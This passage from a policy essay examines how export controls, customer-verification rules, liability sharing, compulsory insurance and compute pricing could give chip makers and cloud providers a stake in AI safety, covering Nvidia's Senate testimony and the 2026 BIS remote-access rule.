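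The cases are also a skewed sample. People know about Parler and Unit 8200 because journalists wrote about them, so publicity naturally seems important. Cloud companies regularly close accounts for fraud, spam and hacking, mostly without press coverage, and they rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to see what prompted the closures. Providers probably have the strongest business reasons to stop harmful use in these cases, since a customer with a stolen credit card is both dangerous to others and bad for business.

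## Which rules would give infrastructure providers a larger stake in safety?

Infrastructure providers that have cut off paying customers have usually done so after bad publicity. Governments could give providers a reason to act earlier by fining them for carelessness or making them share the cost of a disaster. US export controls already make chip sellers responsible for where their chips end up, so these controls are the best available evidence of how such companies respond to such rules.

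### What export controls demand of a chip seller

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, confirmed in May that it looks at who owns a buyer as well as where the buyer is, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A seller therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, just as it would to supply the parent in Shenzhen.

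The law on aiding and abetting gives suppliers a reason not to look at what their customers do. Export law mostly avoids this problem. An exporter is at fault if it knows its chips will reach a forbidden user, and the regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided finding out. BIS can also fine a company that shipped chips without a required licence by honest mistake.

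Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site, gives the maximum civil fine as $374,474 per violation, but the statute allows twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Suppose a chip maker sells $100 million of chips to a questionable buyer at a 75% gross margin, which is about Nvidia's. It makes $75 million on the order and could be fined up to $200 million, so a seller that cared only about money would refuse the order if it thought the chance of being caught was above 37.5%.

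BIS usually settles for less than the maximum. In 2023 it fined Seagate $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences, which BIS estimated was more than twice Seagate's profit on the drives. A fine at the same rate, 27% of sales, would take only about a third of the chip maker's $75 million profit. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to an honest buyer at the same price, so even a modest fine should be enough to make it refuse a doubtful buyer. Deliberate violations are also crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

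### Smuggling, and what Huang told the Senate

Smugglers have moved a lot of chips anyway. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with diverting servers to China. The three allegedly used a company in South-East Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion of the servers, and set out thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. Prosecutors did not accuse Nvidia of a crime in either case.

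Nvidia denied for years that its best chips were being smuggled to China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed they were. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he said the smuggling happened after computer manufacturers had built the chips into data-centre systems. He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them.

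Senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

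*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed did $12 billion of business with Nvidia. If that is right, Nvidia made roughly $9 billion in gross profit from Megaspeed. Nvidia kept selling to it for at least five months, and perhaps well over a year, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, heard about the investigation. A US bank with reason to suspect a customer usually has 30 days to report it, but export law imposes no general duty of this kind.

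### Tracking the chips

One way to find smuggled chips is to check their location remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a built-in key, and the server times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Beijing would need at least about 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a key proposal for strengthening enforcement.

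The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm this. In November the Senate was considering whether to add the bill to its annual defence legislation.

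Nvidia took a partial step in this direction on 30 November, three days before the hearing. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that neoclouds outside the United States will now have to use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's previously optional monitoring software, to verify the identity and location of their chips so that BIS can audit them. Nvidia is also hiring a chief compliance officer from outside the company, who will report to Huang and the board. Huang conceded at the hearing that some customers and countries might not accept the software.

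Export controls have changed whom Nvidia sells to and what it asks of its customers. They may deserve only part of the credit, since Nvidia tightened its rules when its chief executive was about to face hostile senators on television. The threat of lawsuits from people harmed by AI has had no similar visible effect.

The export controls also depend on whether a chip is in China, which is easier to check than whether its buyer develops AI safely. A US developer that has never tested its models for dangerous behaviour can buy as many chips as it can afford, and no export rule gives Nvidia a reason to hesitate over the sale.

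### Rented chips

A Chinese developer that can rent a chip in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle one. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained about reports of this in his opening statement (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). It was legal for years because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that renting out computing was not an export, and repeated this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

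That changed on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The seller and the data centre must both investigate their customers' identity and ownership. An exception covers recommendation systems used by shops and social networks. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American.

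"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or about a fifth of the chips needed to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days. Renting that many would cost around $1.4 million a month at $2.50 an hour each. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres networked to work as one count together, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between sites.

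A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such a customer after buying its chips, even if it was not party to the original sale. Data centres already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

Andy Kim, a Democratic senator, asked Huang about companies that rent out computing, including to customers who might be linked to China's military. Huang said the end users are hard to identify because "obviously they're not my customers". Contractually, they aren't. But two weeks earlier BIS had made Nvidia partly answerable for them, and Nvidia says it will apply the new rule worldwide, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

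### Identity checks for cloud customers

The new export rule concerns foreign adversaries. Earlier proposals would have had American cloud providers check a wider range of customers.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the real owners of companies that rent servers. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and tell the department when a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A provider can't know which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so in practice Americans would have had to identify themselves too. The department does not appear to have finalized the rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that the AI training requirement was based on, but he left in place his own 2021 order,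 which the identity checks were based on.

California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers. It applied to operators of very large computing clusters, with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. When a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for;
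- assess whether it meant to train such a model;
- keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request; and
- be able to shut down the customer's training and running models promptly.

SB 1047 required operators to be able to shut down a customer's servers but did not say when they must do so. CoreWeave can already switch off OpenAI's servers, but its contract lets it suspend service for an order from a court or regulator, not on its own suspicion of misuse. The SB 1047 requirement would have fitted that contract quite well if an agency had the power to order a shutdown, but without such an agency it might have changed nothing.

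Most of the fight over SB 1047 was about its duties for developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic's chief executive thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which left out SB 1047's checks on cloud customers.

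Congress is now mostly interested in China. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit legal power over rented computing. In June two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)). Josh Gottheimer, one of the two, said that companies need "legal clarity" before they report bad actors. The bill would help a provider that wants to report a customer but fears a lawsuit for breaking confidentiality, but it would not make a provider look for misuse it would rather not know about.

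| Proposal or rule | Whom the provider checks | Smallest customer affected | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Foreign customers | Any, for identity; large training runs, for reports | Apparently unfinished |
| SB 1047's cluster clause | All customers | Enough computing for 10^26 operations, or about 40,000 H100s for 90 days | Vetoed in 2024 |
| BIS remote-access rule | Companies based in or owned from embargoed countries or Macau | About 760 H100s | In force |
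| Cloud Security Act | Whomever the provider chooses to report | None set | Introduced in June 2026 |

Only the 2024 proposal would have covered the scammer with eight GPUs and a stolen passport, at least if he was foreign. The others apply to customers who spend millions, and checking those customers costs little relative to revenue. A neocloud that spent $100,000 a year checking each of 50 such customers would pay $5 million a year, while CoreWeave takes in more than $3 billion a quarter. Such checks should therefore do more to make providers careful than to raise prices. Identity checks on every small customer would be more likely to raise prices or drive people away, as they did at banks.

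Some providers have favoured customer checks. In 2023 Microsoft proposed requiring companies that run large AI data centres to know their customers, as banks must. Microsoft already had the staff and lawyers to comply, while a small neocloud would have had to hire them.

### What infrastructure companies lobby for

Nvidia's main lobbying battles have been over where it may sell its chips. In January 2025 it attacked the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips most countries could buy. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned cloud companies that they might be aiding and abetting an export violation if they helped certain foreign customers train advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

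Nvidia then fought the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chip makers serve American buyers before selling to China, and Congress left it out of the defence bill in December 2025. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the act, but this is weak evidence that they were concerned about security, because they would have been first in the queue for the chips.

Some of what Nvidia wanted has since become policy, with conditions. A BIS rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) lets some chips go to China if, among other things, shipments of that chip to China and Macau stay below half of what American users receive. The final buyer must also screen its customers to stop forbidden ones from using the chips remotely. In November Nvidia said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could be sold to countries of concern, and in what quantities, but at the December hearing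 Huang still argued that older American chips should be able to compete abroad.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to resist tracking. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned the company to explain whether its chips contained hidden ways to locate or disable them. Nvidia replied publicly that they did not and should not. Chinese buyers don't want chips that can be tracked, but some US senators do, and Nvidia has wanted to satisfy both.

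### Making AI companies pay for one another

A rule can also let companies choose their own precautions but make them pay for the damage if those precautions fail. Friedman proposes that when an AI developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other leading developers should have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on US state insurance guaranty funds, in which the surviving insurers cover the customers of an insurer that has failed.

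Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which a formula might estimate from its computing, model size and AI revenue. Federal deposit insurance charges banks in a similar way. A developer's rivals would normally pay only after it had run out of money, to discourage it from taking risks at their expense. Friedman is open to exceptions, for example if the failing company is close to a safety breakthrough or if a reckless competitor would buy its assets. He also suggests that companies could insure one another through a mutual, as many large law firms do, and charge members with better safety practices less.

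In the earlier example, a model has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm, and its developer could pay $20 billion. If four other developers had to cover the remaining $80 billion in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the $200 million precaution that halves the risk would cut their expected payments by $160 million, $120 million, $80 million and $40 million respectively. None would pay for the precaution alone, but together they would save $400 million and ought to pay. Friedman expects developers to make safety agreements for this reason, and suggests exempting them from competition law if necessary. Sharing the bill makes it affordable but weakens each company's reason to act, so much depends on whether rivals can cooperate.

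Part of Friedman's reasoning extends to chip makers and cloud providers, though his article doesn't discuss them. The largest of these companies could afford to pay. Cloud providers also have contracts with developers and can refuse them service, which a rival developer can't. But rivals are better at judging whether a safety test was good, and a cloud provider might have to hire them or outside auditors to evaluate one.

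His formula would also need changing. If Nvidia's share rose with the computing power it sold, it would owe the same for a careful customer as for a careless one, and would raise its prices. The share would have to fall when a provider did something to reduce risk, such as refusing to host large training runs that no outsider had examined. A cloud provider could do that. Nvidia could make outside examination a condition of sale, but would find this hard to enforce on chips it had already delivered. The case for including cloud providers is therefore stronger than the case for including chip makers, unless the aim is mainly to compensate victims.

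No legislature appears to have taken up the idea. Developers with good safety records could object that they would be paying for somebody else's mistake. Friedman's answer is that the public pays for it now.

### Compulsory insurance

When Texas made oil and gas drillers buy insurance, the worst of them left the business. Weil, who has written in favour of AI liability, has proposed a similar requirement for AI developers. Cloud providers could help enforce it by asking large customers for proof of insurance before letting them train. The provider would have little to do, because the insurer would have to judge whether the customer was safe.

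The insurance is currently hard to buy. In 2025 three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, published optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Berkley's proposed wording was broader and would have excluded claims from almost any use of AI by the customer.

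Insurers can cope with a large loss by one customer. They are more afraid of a single fault in a popular model that produces thousands of claims on the same day. Some specialists sell cover, such as Munich Re, which since 2018 has insured against AI systems performing worse than promised. General liability cover is small. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though other people it spoke to disputed the figure. Cover of $300 million would be 0.3% of the harm in the $100 billion example.

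A law requiring $20 billion of insurance today would probably amount to a ban. A $300 million requirement would be feasible and might encourage insurers to inspect developers, but it would affect everyday harms such as bad medical advice far more than catastrophes. Only governments or a pool of companies like the one for nuclear reactors could cover the largest losses.

### Making computing dearer, or cheaper for some

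Infrastructure providers set the price of computing power, the main thing AI developers buy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models how a change in that price would affect safety. In the model, developers compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each decides how much to spend on performance, which helps it to win, and how much on safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt everybody. Better performance makes safety harder to achieve. The researchers used a computer to find combinations of choices that no developer would want to change, given what the others were doing.

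When developers are alike, raising the price of computing makes a disaster less likely only if performance grows faster than safety as spending rises. Suppose that doubling the computing used for each multiplies performance by 1.8 and the output of safety work by 1.4. If a higher price halves the computing developers can buy, performance falls to 56% of its old level and safety work to 71%, so safety rises relative to performance. If the two figures were swapped, the higher price would make a disaster more likely. Nobody has measured them well enough to know which is larger, so a tax on GPUs could either raise or lower the risk.

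They also find that a big enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster as small as you like. The subsidised developer gets so far ahead that it can stop racing and be careful, while the others have little hope of catching up and put in less effort. Subsidising a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually lowers the risk too. But if the developer is only somewhat more concerned, a subsidy often makes a disaster more likely, since it can bring the competitors closer together and intensify the race.

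The subsidy works only if whoever pays it can tell which developers care about safety, and all the leading companies say they do. The model also treats spending on computing as the way to improve performance, so it leaves out developers that catch up through better methods. Kaplan credits better methods with most of the recent progress at Anthropic.

Providers are unlikely to offer such a subsidy on their own. Google and Amazon sell computing to Anthropic and own shares in it, but they are investing for a return and have not made the deals depend on safety tests. A discount that did depend on such tests, like the $150 million one described earlier, would be a more modest policy. It would reward a particular precaution, whereas the subsidy in the model works by ending the competition. No government appears to have adopted either policy.

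### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors would audit against are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

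Nvidia signed similar promises in September 2023, when it joined the voluntary AI safety commitments that the Biden White House gathered. Those covered the companies' own AI models, and the new ones also seem to concern each company's own conduct. An auditor at Nvidia could examine the open models it publishes, but nothing in the reported terms would have the auditor assess whether Nvidia should supply a particular developer. Google and SpaceX are also infrastructure providers, but they signed mainly because they build frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave are not among the six signatories.

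The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline faces embarrassment but no fine. Embarrassment may still have some effect, given how much publicity has mattered in other cases. The accord could also matter in court. If six of the largest companies hire safety auditors, a jury might well think a seventh that didn't was careless. This would make the accord more useful against developers than against their suppliers, at least until someone writes a version about the suppliers' customers.

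### Objections to all of these rules

An American neocloud that required a passport and a project description would lose some customers to foreign hosts that required neither, and the dangerous ones would be the most eager to move. This objection to such checks seems right for small users, since no American rule is likely to stop a determined scammer from finding eight GPUs somewhere.

Most of the world's best AI chips come from American designers, and US export law still applies to them abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore require a foreign data centre to check its customers before it gets any chips, as it now does, and it has threatened trade measures against countries that tolerate evasion. But each new condition also gives foreign buyers another reason to prefer Huawei's chips once these are good enough, as Nvidia has been telling Congress for years. This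 effect is hard to see now because chips are scarce.

Some of the rules threaten privacy more than others. Asking a company that rents 10,000 GPUs for its name and purpose reveals very little, but searching its servers could expose patients' records or a newspaper's sources. A rule that punished cloud providers whenever a customer did harm would push them to search, since that is the surest way to avoid punishment. Lawmakers could limit this by specifying what a provider must check, as the 1996 law did for banks and pollution, and by accepting outside test results in place of access to the data.

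The remaining objection is that such rules could concentrate power. Curl and Rozenshtein list this among the things lawmakers should weigh, but note that a less centralised industry can also be harder to police. A few companies sell most of the world's AI computing. If the law expects them to decide which customers are safe enough to serve, a start-up that Amazon and Microsoft both reject may have no way to appeal, even though both companies compete with AI start-ups.

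Governments could abuse the power too. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the US defence secretary announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing. The formal order that followed was narrower, and Anthropic sued. But the episode shows how quickly an official could use control of computing against a developer for reasons other than its models being unsafe, or even for insisting on a safeguard.

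This is an argument against giving either a minister or a chief executive full discretion. It is a weaker argument against a rule that lists the grounds for refusing service, requires written reasons and lets the customer go to court. Bank customers often have none of these protections, and a shop whose account has been closed may never learn why.
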